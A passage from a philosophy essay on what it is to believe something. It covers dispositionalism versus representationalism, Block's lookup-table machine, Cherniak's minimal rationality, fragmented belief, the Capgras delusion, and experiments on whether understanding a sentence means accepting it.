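| Twins, only one woman knows Sam | 44 / 40 / 16 | 34 / 32 / 34 |

Stich's own story divided people almost evenly, which counts against his prediction. The women's past acquaintance with Sam made a statistically significant difference (p < .05), but the stated purpose and the emphasis on similarities did not. Hewson concluded that ordinary judgments favour an account on which sameness of belief depends only on what happens inside the believers.

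The twin results don't support this very well. When both women know Sam, the one who sees Jim mistakes him for Sam and falsely believes that Sam is walking past. The other woman truly believes the same thing. A person who cares only about whom a belief concerns could therefore answer "same". When the women use the name for different people, fewer participants said that the beliefs were the same. This suggests that many of them cared whom the beliefs were about, as we would expect on a causal theory.

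The participants' comments are less helpful to the atomist. Many who said that the two men had different beliefs about Ike didn't mention the politicians, but said that a Victorian and a modern man would have different ideas about golf. A substantial proportion said that they couldn't answer without knowing more about what else the men believed. Hewson gives no figures for these comments. The participants were mostly volunteers, and fewer than forty answered each version of a question. The experiment was also about whether two people share a belief, so it doesn't show whether most people would deny that Mrs. T has one.

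### A few required connections

Many philosophers seek a position between atomism and holism, on which a belief requires a few particular connections and can survive changes in everything else. Block calls this molecularism in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*. For example, "chase" might mean *try to catch*. A person would then need the concepts of trying and catching to believe that a dog was chasing a squirrel, but she would not need to know anything in particular about squirrels. Molecularism correctly implies that Mrs. T, who no longer connects "assassinated" with killing, lacks beliefs about assassination. It also allows that Shakespeare and the physician both believe that blood is red.

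It is hard to say which connections a belief requires. In *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, Yen discusses Fodor and Lepore's argument that any view requiring some connections turns into holism. "Chase" is unusually easy because it has something like a definition. "Giraffe" has none that most people know. The best candidate for a required belief may be that giraffes are animals, but Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. If we discovered this about giraffes, we could stop believing that they were animals and still believe that they were tall.

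A molecularist could require enough beliefs from some group rather than one particular belief. A person might count as having beliefs about giraffes if she knew a few of the usual things, such as what they look like or that they are tall, are animals, or live in Africa. No single item would be necessary, but someone who knew none of them would not count as having beliefs about giraffes. This requirement falls between the weak claim and the strong one, and it suits boron, since different people know different things about it. Mrs. T would not know enough of the items on any reasonable list for "assassinated".

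The molecularist must still say what belongs on each list and how many items are enough, which can be hard. The quiz pupil never connected giraffes with milk, so if believing that giraffes are mammals requires that connection, he doesn't believe it. But a younger child who has never heard about the milk may call giraffes mammals because she has learned that mammals are animals with fur. Most parents would say that she believes giraffes are mammals.

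## Belief as a pattern of behaviour and response, with or without a stored sentence

Parents who say their young daughter believes giraffes are mammals are judging by what she says about giraffes, what she expects of them and what surprises her. Fodor and most functionalists treat this as evidence of an inner state, which they identify with the belief. Dispositionalists and interpretationists identify the belief with the pattern of behaviour and response itself, whatever produces it.

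The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces dispositionalism about belief with an imaginary visitor. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States, and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist in the Democratic Party. Nobody knows what is going on in his head, and he may have no inner sentences or even anything we would call a brain. It still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points and that the main income tax form is normally due on April 15. A dispositionalist can accept that nothing could act so much like a person without representations inside it, and still hold that the representations matter only because they produce the pattern of behaviour and response.

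### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's version starts from the ways we predict what people will do. We can predict a diver's path to the water from the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. We can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill because we know what hearts are for, which is the design stance. But neither stance helps us much to predict that Heddy will board up her windows, telephone certain people and stock up on food. We predict that by taking the intentional stance, in which we suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming, wants to be safe and will act rationally.

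On Dennett's view, a system believes that P if attributing this belief to it helps to capture, simply and fairly accurately, a pattern in its behaviour that would be hard to see from the physical or design stance. Having beliefs consists in nothing more than this. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would therefore have beliefs. Donald Davidson's interpretationism is more demanding, because it concerns language. He imagines meeting a being whose language is wholly unfamiliar and trying to work it out from what the being does and says in its surroundings. A believer is a being whose language could be worked out in this way.

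On Dennett's view, beliefs are not just an interpreter's invention, even though a belief report can be true of Heddy without naming any item in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs, on this view, to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but some countries lie on the equator and others don't, and this tells us something about where they are. Dennett and Davidson do allow that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit a person equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

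### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Interpretationists look for patterns that an outside observer could detect, so they have trouble accounting for a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and makes sure nobody ever finds out. Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism also counts what goes on in private. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) begins with the idea of a stereotype, a cluster of properties that we associate with a kind of thing. Tigers stereotypically have stripes and four legs, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype for being hot-tempered consists of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. To have a hot temper is just to fit that stereotype well enough, and Schwitzgebel thinks belief works the same way.

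His example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with this belief are behavioural. Joe will say that there is beer if someone asks, and will go to the fridge when he wants one. Others are phenomenal, meaning that they concern conscious experience. He would feel surprised, not just look surprised, if he opened the door and found no beer. Others are cognitive, such as his readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this stereotype closely enough, in the respects that matter in the context.

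Joe might also be stingy, and tell a thirsty guest that he has nothing to drink. That doesn't count against his having the belief, because the exception is contained, and he will get himself a beer once the guest leaves. If he denied having any beer when he wasn't lying, hadn't misunderstood the question and had nothing to lose, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways too, and would start to doubt that he knew about the beer.

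No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Schwitzgebel points out that people can feel inner agreement when they say a sentence to themselves, even if they don't really understand the words. This account explains the usual verdict that Mrs. T did not believe her sentence about McKinley, because she could still affirm it but had lost nearly all the other dispositions in the stereotype. A stored sentence that produced no dispositions would not be a belief either.

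The account refers freely to other beliefs and desires. For example, Joe goes to the fridge only if he wants beer. This is not circular, because Schwitzgebel is trying to say when it is correct to describe someone as believing something, not to translate talk of belief into talk of something else. The drawback is that his account does little to explain how a purely physical creature could have beliefs, which was a large part of what functionalists hoped to do.

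### Geraldine

Schwitzgebel's main argument is that people often fit a stereotype only in part. In his example, Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana, but she usually won't admit this to herself. At lunch she deplores a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and denies with complete sincerity that Adam has any such problem. When her husband worries about Adam, she defends him. Yet she feels afraid when Adam slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and when he says he hasn't been smoking, she sees through the denial. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in another she would sincerely take it back.

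Schwitzgebel concludes that Geraldine is in between believing and not believing that Adam smokes. Once we have described how she is disposed to act, feel and reason, he says, there is no further fact about what she believes "underneath it all". If we said instead that her belief changes with the situation, it would be hard to say what she believes on an ordinary afternoon while she is absorbed in a client's account. She isn't just unsure either, because someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance that Adam smoked would hesitate whenever the subject came up, whereas Geraldine is confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning.

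How we should describe such a person also depends on why we are asking. In another of his examples, a child studying for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether they were religious refugees, warriors or American natives. If we are guessing her score on a quiz about dates, we may well say she believes that they landed there in 1620. If we want to know what she understands about the settlement of America, we probably won't, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases. The same presumably goes for the pupil who learned that giraffes are mammals and did nothing with the information.

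### Too many stored contents

Schwitzgebel also thinks that proponents of stored-content theories claim to know too much about the mind. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he says that they treat a "cartoon sketch of the mind" as though it were real. He raises the problem of tacit belief, which the earlier planets example also illustrates: it is unclear which of a person's countless nearly redundant beliefs she has stored. He also raises the problem of causal specification, which is that it is unclear which of those beliefs was causally active on a particular occasion.

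Schwitzgebel's example is Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager, and that there is probably some cheap beer where her roommate usually puts it. If such descriptions can vary in nine independent ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion contents that she might have retrieved. The view he is attacking requires an exact answer about which one, or which 37, led her to get up. He thinks it is silly to look for this answer, much like looking for the one precisely correct sentence stating the cause of the First World War.

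A defender of representations might say that Cynthia has a single detailed map of the kitchen, and that all these sentences describe it roughly. But the map would then imply more than she believes. If it contains a triangle, it implies that the angles add up to 180 degrees, which she may not believe because she may never have learned any geometry. She also has beliefs about the ketchup in the same fridge, the table beside it, and the shop where she bought the table. If each has its own map, the original problem returns. If they all belong to one map of everything she knows, every thought she has involves that map, and it no longer makes sense to talk of retrieving one belief rather than another.

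This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects each belief we would ordinarily report to match a stored item, but less so for Fodor, who required only that some sentence be involved when a belief causes an action. He could say that Cynthia retrieved one particular sentence and that "she believes there's beer in the fridge" is our approximate report of it. That would be a prediction about what psychologists will find. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls it empirically unsupported at best and contrasts it with the well-supported claim that the visual system represents motion.

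### What representations are supposed to explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who hold that beliefs are relations to structured representations, reply that dispositionalism describes what a theory of belief ought to explain. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, they argue, a disposition to fetch beer needs a mental event to trigger it, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation.

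Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's clearest evidence comes from an old card-sorting experiment. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts, even though the two piles are the same. They explain the difference by the form of what people believed about their task. The second group's belief contained negations, so a person holding a spade had to work out that it was neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can add "sorts slowly" to the dispositions that go with that belief, but this repeats the result without explaining it.

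They also deny that in-between cases favour dispositionalism. A stored representation may be hard to retrieve, like some of the phone-book man's entries, and a mind can keep inconsistent representations in separate places. On their account, Geraldine has stored both that Adam smokes and that he doesn't. Talk of teenagers and drugs activates both, the conflict makes her uncomfortable, and she relieves the discomfort by being especially hard on her friend. Their theory therefore explains a detail that Schwitzgebel merely reports. But a mother who only suspected the truth and dreaded it might behave the same way at lunch.

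Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, develop this reply by sorting the cases according to their causes. A man who can no longer recall an old friend's name, but would pick it out from a list, has stored the name but has trouble retrieving it. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but argues otherwise in debates, has two conflicting beliefs. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but the next morning, half awake, he drives towards it anyway. His new belief has failed to override an older belief or a habit. Saying that all three men partly match a stereotype overlooks these differences.

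Schwitzgebel gives this some attention. His original paper lists common ways of departing from a stereotype, with separate entries for partial forgetting and self-deception, and he expects scientists to investigate why people depart in these ways. But he denies that their findings would reveal what Geraldine really believed. In the 2022 article, he argues that saying a person has two contradictory beliefs helps nobody. To make the statement intelligible, we have to explain that the person acts and reacts one way in some respects and another way in others, and that explanation is already the dispositional description. He allows that there may be good reasons to say the person has contradictory representations, but "representation is not belief".

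Moore and Botterill come close to agreeing. They say that having a representation that p doesn't settle whether a person really believes that p, and they accept some vagueness about this. Their theory has no rule for when a representation that affects a single subsystem once in a lifetime is enough for belief. So the two sides may disagree less about Geraldine than about whether "belief" should refer to the pattern or to its causes.

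Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would deny that this is a choice of words, because they think our view of what beliefs are should come from whatever best explains how beliefs behave. Schwitzgebel answers with a comparison to personality. Suppose someone insisted that every extravert must have an inner switch set to "E", since otherwise we would have no causal explanation of extraverted behaviour. Something inside extraverts does explain their behaviour, and it might even turn out to be a switch, but we shouldn't define extraversion as having one. He likewise allows that a representation of P might be present whenever someone believes that P. In an earlier post on his blog, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he went further and said he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the structure a person has when she believes, say, that her daughter is at school.

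The card experiment is good evidence that people represent instructions in a form with parts, and that the form affects what they do. It doesn't show that the representation is the belief. Glass and dry twigs are both fragile, but for different reasons, so explaining why glass breaks doesn't show that twigs aren't fragile. If Rudolfo sorted cards at the same speed under both instructions, we would conclude that his mind worked differently from ours, not that he didn't know his task.

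### Do beliefs have stereotypes?

Moore and Botterill also object to the comparison with personality. A greedy or short-tempered person tends to show it in recognizable ways, but they argue that a belief by itself doesn't incline anyone to do anything in particular. Gene, for example, expected rain and took no umbrella. Schwitzgebel treats such cases as excusable exceptions. Moore and Botterill think he was misled by his example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. That belief has typical effects in his society because most people there like beer and offer it to guests. In a household that regarded alcohol as a contamination, the same belief might lead someone to throw the bottles out or leave the house.

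Other beliefs have no typical effects even among people with ordinary tastes. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may pull up the duvet or leap out of bed, depending on whether she has a train to catch, and may do something else in an airport or on a battlefield. Some beliefs hardly connect with anyone's desires, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena. About all we can say is that a person who has it will affirm it if she wants to be informative. According to Moore and Botterill, a belief stores information, and how a person uses the information depends on everything else about her. Defining a belief by its effects is like defining the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes by various means of transport.

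They underestimate what Schwitzgebel can include in a stereotype. A woman who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be surprised to read that he died in Paris, would conclude that he died on an island, and would notice the mistake in a film that showed him dying elsewhere. She needs no special interest in Napoleon to do any of this. The early riser's dispositions do make a very long list, but Schwitzgebel admitted from the beginning that no one could finish writing one. He says we can still tell what belongs on it, even for a belief nobody has ever considered, such as that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard.

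To draw up the stereotype, we presumably start from what it would be for the ball to be full of custard and work out how someone who took that to be so would act, given what she wanted. If so, we must grasp the content before we can draw up the stereotype, and the stereotype can't explain the content. This limits what dispositionalism explains, but it gives no support to the idea that beliefs are stored sentences. Schwitzgebel could leave content to a separate theory, as many functionalists do, and still say that to take the content to be true is to fit the pattern.

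In his most recent statement of the view, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel keeps its main claim that facts about actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience determine all the facts about belief. He also mentions "transitional cognitive states", but says we should ultimately understand these in terms of behaviour and experience too. In a draft of the paper, he claims that this kind of account is better than its rivals on intuitive and practical grounds and not systematically worse on scientific ones.

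### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine to test how much behaviour alone can show. A judge may hold a typed conversation with the machine for up to an hour. Only so many characters can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers go through all of them and store in the machine every one in which at least one party talks sense throughout. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types out what comes next, until the hour is up.

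A simple calculation shows how large the collection must be. Suppose that each of the judge's remarks has ten words, and that at each word she has on average ten sensible choices. She can then make 10<sup>10</sup> different opening remarks. To save space, let the machine store just one reply to each. After any of these replies the judge again has 10<sup>10</sup> choices, so for the nth exchange the machine needs

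> (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>n</sup> = 10<sup>10n</sup> stored replies.

| Exchange | Replies the machine must have ready |
|---|---|
| 1st | 10<sup>10</sup> (ten billion) |
| 2nd | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 4th | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| 8th | 10<sup>80</sup> |

Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If the machine's replies are also ten words long, eight exchanges come to 160 words, or about a minute of talk. An hour at that rate would take about 480 exchanges, and the last would need 10<sup>4800</sup> replies. These figures are too low because they exclude any nonsense the judge might type.

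For an hour, then, the machine talks as sensibly as any person, yet it seems to understand nothing. If the judge asks whether giraffes are mammals, it types "yes", and if she then asks whether they produce milk, it types that the mothers do. The programmers inferred the second answer from the first when they selected the conversations, and the machine only looks up the result. Its memory contains a vast number of copies of the sentence "giraffes are mammals", but it never uses any of them as a premise. Those who define belief by inner sentences or causal roles can therefore say what the machine lacks, which is much the same as what the drawer lacks.

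A purely behavioural account has no comparable answer. If believing is being disposed to answer sensibly, and the machine would answer every question as sensibly as a woman would, then the machine believes as much as she does. Requiring more than conversation doesn't help, because we could put the machine in a robot body and have programmers list every possible sequence of camera images with a suitable movement for each. The table would be even larger, but the robot would find its way around the zoo without thinking.

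Dennett's definition seems to count the machine as a believer too. To predict its next reply from its design, we would have to consult a table too large to fit in the universe, but we could get a good idea of the reply by asking what a person who knew about giraffes would say. Dennett recommends the intentional stance in just this kind of situation.

Schwitzgebel has a better reply, since he counts feelings. The machine presumably feels no surprise and never says anything silently to itself, so it lacks a large part of every stereotype. But this reply relies heavily on consciousness. Suppose a second robot also feels nothing, but stores "giraffes are mammals" once and uses it as a premise whenever it is relevant. Deleting that sentence would change many of its answers together, while deleting one entry from Block's machine would spoil only one reply in one conversation. Most people would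 probably say that the second robot comes closer to believing something, and the absence of feeling can't explain why, because neither robot feels anything.

The natural explanation is that only the second robot draws conclusions, and Schwitzgebel does include dispositions to draw conclusions. If drawing a conclusion is just a matter of what the robot says, does and experiences, the two robots are alike in this respect too. If it requires one inner state to bring about another, he can tell them apart, but only by looking at how they produce their answers, so his account would no longer be entirely superficial. He could accept this without accepting inner sentences, because he would require only that some inference occur, whatever its form.

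Someone might object that Block's machine couldn't exist. Anything that fits inside a head or a building is too small to store a separate reply for every conversation, so it must reuse the same information in different ones. An hour of sensible talk is therefore excellent evidence of something like reasoning. Block answered that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A behaviourist who adds that the replies must come from a store of reasonable size has admitted that it matters how a system produces them. Block's answer seems right, but we can still treat sensible behaviour as evidence of reasoning in ordinary cases. We are entitled to assume that Rudolfo works out his clients' taxes, since no table of results would fit in his head, and we would probably reconsider if we learned that one did.

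## How disconnected and inconsistent human beliefs can be

Block's machine draws no conclusions from the sentences it stores, whereas people draw some. But people also miss many useful conclusions and contradict themselves without noticing, so any coherence requirement for belief must be one that busy, forgetful people can meet.

### Some inferences, but not all

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, looks for such a requirement between two extremes. One is the theory that a person believes whatever she would affirm. This theory requires no inferences and allows any number of contradictions, so knowing someone's beliefs would let us predict what she will say but almost nothing about what she will do. It would also count Mrs. T's remark about McKinley as a belief, since she affirmed it to the end.

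At the other extreme, a believer would draw every useful conclusion from her beliefs, which nobody does. When Cherniak wrote, mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the axioms of arithmetic imply Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. None of them had found out, but that was no reason to doubt that they believed the axioms.

Cherniak's own conditions, slightly simplified, are these:

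> A person with a given set of beliefs and desires draws some, though perhaps not all, of the sound conclusions that seem useful to her. If her beliefs contradict each other, she removes some of the contradictions, though perhaps not all.

Cherniak holds that a person has beliefs only if she draws some of the conclusions that seem useful to her. A conclusion seems useful if, judging by her own beliefs, it would help her get what she wants. Suppose a man who lives below a dam believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If he never drew useful conclusions, even to save his life, his supposed beliefs could not lead him to flee, and Cherniak would deny that he had them. Someone who starts from p and infers only "p and p", then "p and p and p", never makes a logical mistake but still fails the condition, because those conclusions are useless.

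Cherniak argues by elimination that having beliefs requires some rationality, but not perfect rationality. We constantly predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, for instance when we step onto a crossing in front of a driver. We couldn't do this if believers didn't have to be rational at all, because they might do anything. If they had to be perfectly rational, no one would qualify as a believer. The argument doesn't establish how much rationality is required. Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection, and Cherniak answers that psychology can. People find some inferences much easier than others, and missing an easy one counts more heavily against having the belief.

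Cherniak left open whether there is any particular inference that every believer must be able to make. *The Universality of Logic* argues that some logical abilities belong to every rational creature, whatever its psychology. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek develops a more definite version of Cherniak's idea, in which a minimally rational believer sees the direct consequences of her beliefs and avoids blatant contradictions.

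Cherniak mostly states his conditions for a whole set of beliefs. A person could meet those conditions with thousands of ordinary beliefs and still have one stored sentence that did nothing, so the conditions don't settle whether that sentence is a belief. In one passage he does discuss a single belief, and says that someone who generally failed to draw the useful conclusions from p would not believe p. That would count against the quiz pupil's having a belief, but only if he had some use for conclusions about giraffes.

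### What a full check would take

A calculation by Cherniak, reported by Hauptli, shows that even the most careful person could not use truth tables to rule out every contradiction among their beliefs. Each additional independent belief doubles the number of rows in the table. Cherniak's imaginary computer checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 3.3 × 10<sup>-24</sup> seconds, so it could check about 1.9 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows in its twenty billion years.

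| Independent beliefs | Rows to check | Finished in twenty billion years? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Yes |
| 137 | 1.7 × 10<sup>41</sup> | Yes, just |
| 138 | 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> | No |

A computer that uses truth tables to check beliefs for contradictions could handle only one more belief if it were twice as fast. Faster methods exist for many sets of beliefs, but computer scientists generally doubt that any method is quick for every set. Cherniak adds that even trying to remove every contradiction would be irrational for a person, since she would have to neglect more urgent things.

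Sometimes it is even reasonable to accept an inconsistency knowingly. Most people would agree that at least one of their beliefs is false, and adding this to their other beliefs guarantees that they can't all be true. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, observes that how odd this admission sounds depends on how many beliefs it covers. It is absurd to say "It is raining, and my belief that it is raining is false," but modest to say that at least one of all the things you believe is false.

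### Beliefs in separate files

Cherniak traces many human lapses to the structure of memory. Psychologists distinguish a short-term memory, which holds about six items that a person is currently thinking about, from a long-term memory that holds the rest. On the simplest version of this model, a belief stored in long-term memory has no effect until she recalls it. She can combine two beliefs, or notice that they conflict, only when she has both in mind. Because she can't search her whole memory each time, she has to file beliefs by subject and look in the files most likely to be relevant.

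In Cherniak's example, Smith knows that a flame can ignite gasoline and that the match in his hand has a flame, yet he holds the match near a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty. Cherniak suggests that Smith filed the first belief under ways of starting fires and the second under sources of light. Because he was looking for light, he checked only the second file. It is simpler to suppose that Smith believed all along that flames ignite gasoline, and didn't recall it, than to suppose that he briefly stopped believing it. If he had stopped, we would have to say that people lose and regain beliefs every time they are forgetful.

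Something similar may have delayed the discovery of penicillin. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered it, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacteria cultures, and that a clear spot means the bacteria aren't growing. They didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing. Cherniak supposes that they stored the first fact with practical advice about contamination and the second with microbiological theory. This is a plausible guess, but he has no separate evidence about how their memories were arranged.

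*Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) recounts a lapse of his own that David Lewis described in 1982. Lewis believed that Nassau Street was parallel to a railway, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so if Lewis had believed everything that followed from these beliefs together, he would have believed that the moon was made of cheese. He said that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him on different occasions. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he never believed the contradiction. When he put the three beliefs together, he changed his mind about both directions.

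Andy Egan argued in 2008 that even a mind with unlimited memory and speed could benefit from being fragmented. If a mind forms some beliefs before checking them, a false one does less harm if it stays in one fragment than if all the mind's other beliefs immediately change to fit it. Elga and Rayo developed the idea differently, by asking what information a person can use for each purpose, as with Jack and apartment 23-H. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this redescribes people's lapses without explaining them. Their own account, on which the mind stores conflicting representations separately, would explain the lapses, but it would be more convincing if psychologists could identify the separate stores from other evidence.

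Lewis could combine his belief about the street with what he knew about where the sun sets and how to get to a particular shop. The belief was cut off from only some of his other beliefs, and only until something brought them to mind together. The psychologist William McGuire found that asking people to state their opinions on related matters tends to make those opinions more consistent, which he called the Socratic effect. Such questions would not have helped Mrs. T, because she had lost the beliefs that could have given her sentence a use. They also would not help an ordinary speaker use a stored rule of grammar, because questions can't bring the rule to mind.

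Cherniak also argues that files can't be too small. A very large file takes too long to search, but if files are tiny, a person will often look in the wrong one and miss what she needs. A memory in which every sentence had its own file would be nearly useless. He adds that nobody could have only the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, an instance of the weak claim that a belief needs some others.

These examples allow only a modest coherence requirement. A belief must be able to combine with some of its owner's other beliefs, but it can stay separate from many of them, and can contradict some for years. Cherniak applies a stricter standard to beliefs that a person has in mind at the same time. If Jones is thinking that a = b and that b = c, but can't see that a = c, we would suspect that he isn't really considering both. Some psychiatric patients also seem to fall short of this standard, because they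 keep asserting something bizarre while people remind them of the reasons against it.

### The Capgras delusion

A patient with the Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has taken the place of someone close to him, often his wife. According to a leading explanation, he still recognizes her face but no longer feels the usual familiarity when he sees it. He may agree that his story sounds incredible and still refuse to give it up. Yet many patients never search for the missing relative or call the police, and some live peacefully with the supposed impostor.

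Gregory Currie argued that such patients don't believe what they say. On his view, the patient imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife and mistakes this imagining for a belief. He is therefore sincere when he says he believes it, but wrong about his own state of mind. This would explain why the thought fits so badly with his other beliefs and why he does so little about it. Similarly, an actor who plays a jealous husband doesn't hire a detective, though the actor, unlike the patient, knows that he is pretending.

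In 2005, Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie used a dispositional account like Schwitzgebel's to defend the view that delusions are beliefs. Capgras patients have many of the dispositions we would expect. They sincerely assert the delusion, argue for it, and are often suspicious of the supposed impostor, whom a few have attacked. When a patient does nothing, something other than a lack of belief may be stopping him. He may realize that the police would think him mad, for example, or his illness may have dulled the feelings that would normally move him to act.

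Lisa Bortolotti compares delusions with ordinary irrational beliefs. People keep prejudices despite good evidence, contradict themselves, and fail to act on convictions they profess. If these failings showed that delusions aren't beliefs, they would also rule out much of what we normally call belief. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks beliefs must be rational, but it doesn't show that every delusion is a belief. A deluded man may say his wife is missing yet not look for her. Few husbands who believed this would fail to look, and ordinary inconsistency is rarely so striking.

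The answer may differ between patients. One who locks the supposed impostor out and goes looking for his wife surely believes that she is missing. Another who repeats the claim over breakfast while passing her the toast is much more like Geraldine, who was in between believing and not believing that her son smoked. But even the second patient's sentence isn't isolated in the way that Mrs. T's was, because he understands it and may conclude from it that the woman is lying about her name. The main thing he lacks is the usual link between belief and action.

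### Whether understanding a sentence means accepting it

Currie assumes that people can have a thought in mind without believing it. Descartes also thought they could, since he held that a person first understands an idea and then decides whether to accept or reject it. Spinoza held that a person accepts an idea in understanding it, and can reject it only afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare Spinoza's mind to a library that labels its fiction but not its nonfiction. If a new novel reaches the shelves before anyone has read it, a librarian will take it for nonfiction.

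If rejecting an idea takes an extra step, interrupting people should cause them to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. In the first experiment, 35 women read 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly to learn Hopi words, which were actually nonsense. Each sentence stayed on a screen for eight seconds. After a pause of two or ten seconds, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the participant had to press a button quickly. At the end, the women answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

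In the second experiment, researchers showed 20 women the faces of smiling men and told them that some of the men were happy and others were sad but pretending to be happy. The word "true" or "false" appeared before or after each face. The researchers later discarded two of the women's results. The table gives the percentage of items that participants later identified correctly.

| Item | Without interruption | With interruption |
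|---|---|---|
| True sentence | 55 | 58 |
| False sentence | 55 | 35 |
| Genuine smile | 60 | 65 |
| False smile | 65 | 35 |

As Spinoza's view predicts, interruption reduced accuracy only for false items. Participants weren't just inclined to guess "true", since they labelled only 3 per cent of the sentences they had never seen as true and 8 per cent as false. But the samples were small. Each woman in the first experiment was interrupted on only two false sentences. The women called 33 per cent of these true, compared with 21 per cent of the uninterrupted false sentences, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = .067). In the second experiment, knowing in advance that a smile was false didn't seem to help, but that finding depended on one interrupted face per participant.

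In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. They then quickly read some sentences about glarks without judging them, and judged the same sentences about ten seconds later. Gilbert and colleagues report that merely reading a false sentence made students more likely to judge it true.

In 1993, Gilbert and others reported stronger evidence of belief than a wrong answer on a memory test. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes how participants read a fictional police report that contained details labelled as false. When a second task distracted them, they recommended longer prison sentences if the false details made the crime look worse, and shorter ones if the details favoured the accused. They apparently reasoned from these details as people reason from their beliefs.

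Mandelbaum argues in *Thinking is Believing* that people can't withhold assent from any proposition they consider, because the mind forms beliefs by something like a reflex. If he is right, a sentence goes into the belief box as soon as its holder understands it. This wouldn't make a drawer or a parrot a believer, since neither understands anything. Nor would it make every sentence in a person's memory a belief, because she could reject a sentence and still remember it. But we would have to explain how a sentence leaves the belief box rather than how it gets in.

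Critics pointed out that learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, as in the Hopi sentences, tells someone almost nothing about what a twyrin is, so she has little to remember except the original sentence and the label "false". Psychologists later compared sentences of this kind with ones that are informative even when false. Interruption made people forget that the uninformative sentences were false, but not that the informative ones were. So the original results may reflect how hard it is to remember a bare "false", rather than how people understand sentences in general.

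The Hopi sentences also gave participants no reason to expect either answer, whereas most claims in ordinary life are more or less plausible. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the experiment with statements about the real world. Participants mistook more false statements for true than true ones for false when the statements were plausible, and the pattern reversed when they were implausible. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, explain that this is a problem for Gilbert because, if people accept every new statement before assessing it, its plausibility can't affect whether they accept it at first.

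A defender of Spinoza could say that people accept an implausible statement for an instant, but reject it before they learn the official answer. In the original Hopi experiment, they would have had at least ten seconds to do so. This reply is consistent with the new results, but it makes the old ones weaker evidence for Spinoza's view. If readers can accept and then reject a statement before the word "true" or "false" appears, a later test can't show what they did in the first instant.

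Brain imaging has not settled the matter. In *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) used a kind of shell game to lead people either to believe that an object was in a certain place or merely to think about its being there. They found more activity in part of the right frontal lobe when people had the thought without the belief, and took this as a sign that the brain was suppressing a belief. But keeping a possibility in mind without endorsing it may also take effort, even for someone who never believed it. And if Bernhard and colleagues are right, people can still come to think something without believing it, which is all Currie's account needs.

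The experiments are good evidence that people sometimes come to treat a plausible new statement as true because they have lost track of the fact that it is false. They are much weaker evidence that someone who knows about giraffes must accept "giraffes are reptiles", even briefly, to understand it.

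## Sentences kept outside the head: notebooks, databases and retrieved text

People who expect to forget something often write it down. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the written sentence can be one of the writer's beliefs, even while nobody is reading it.

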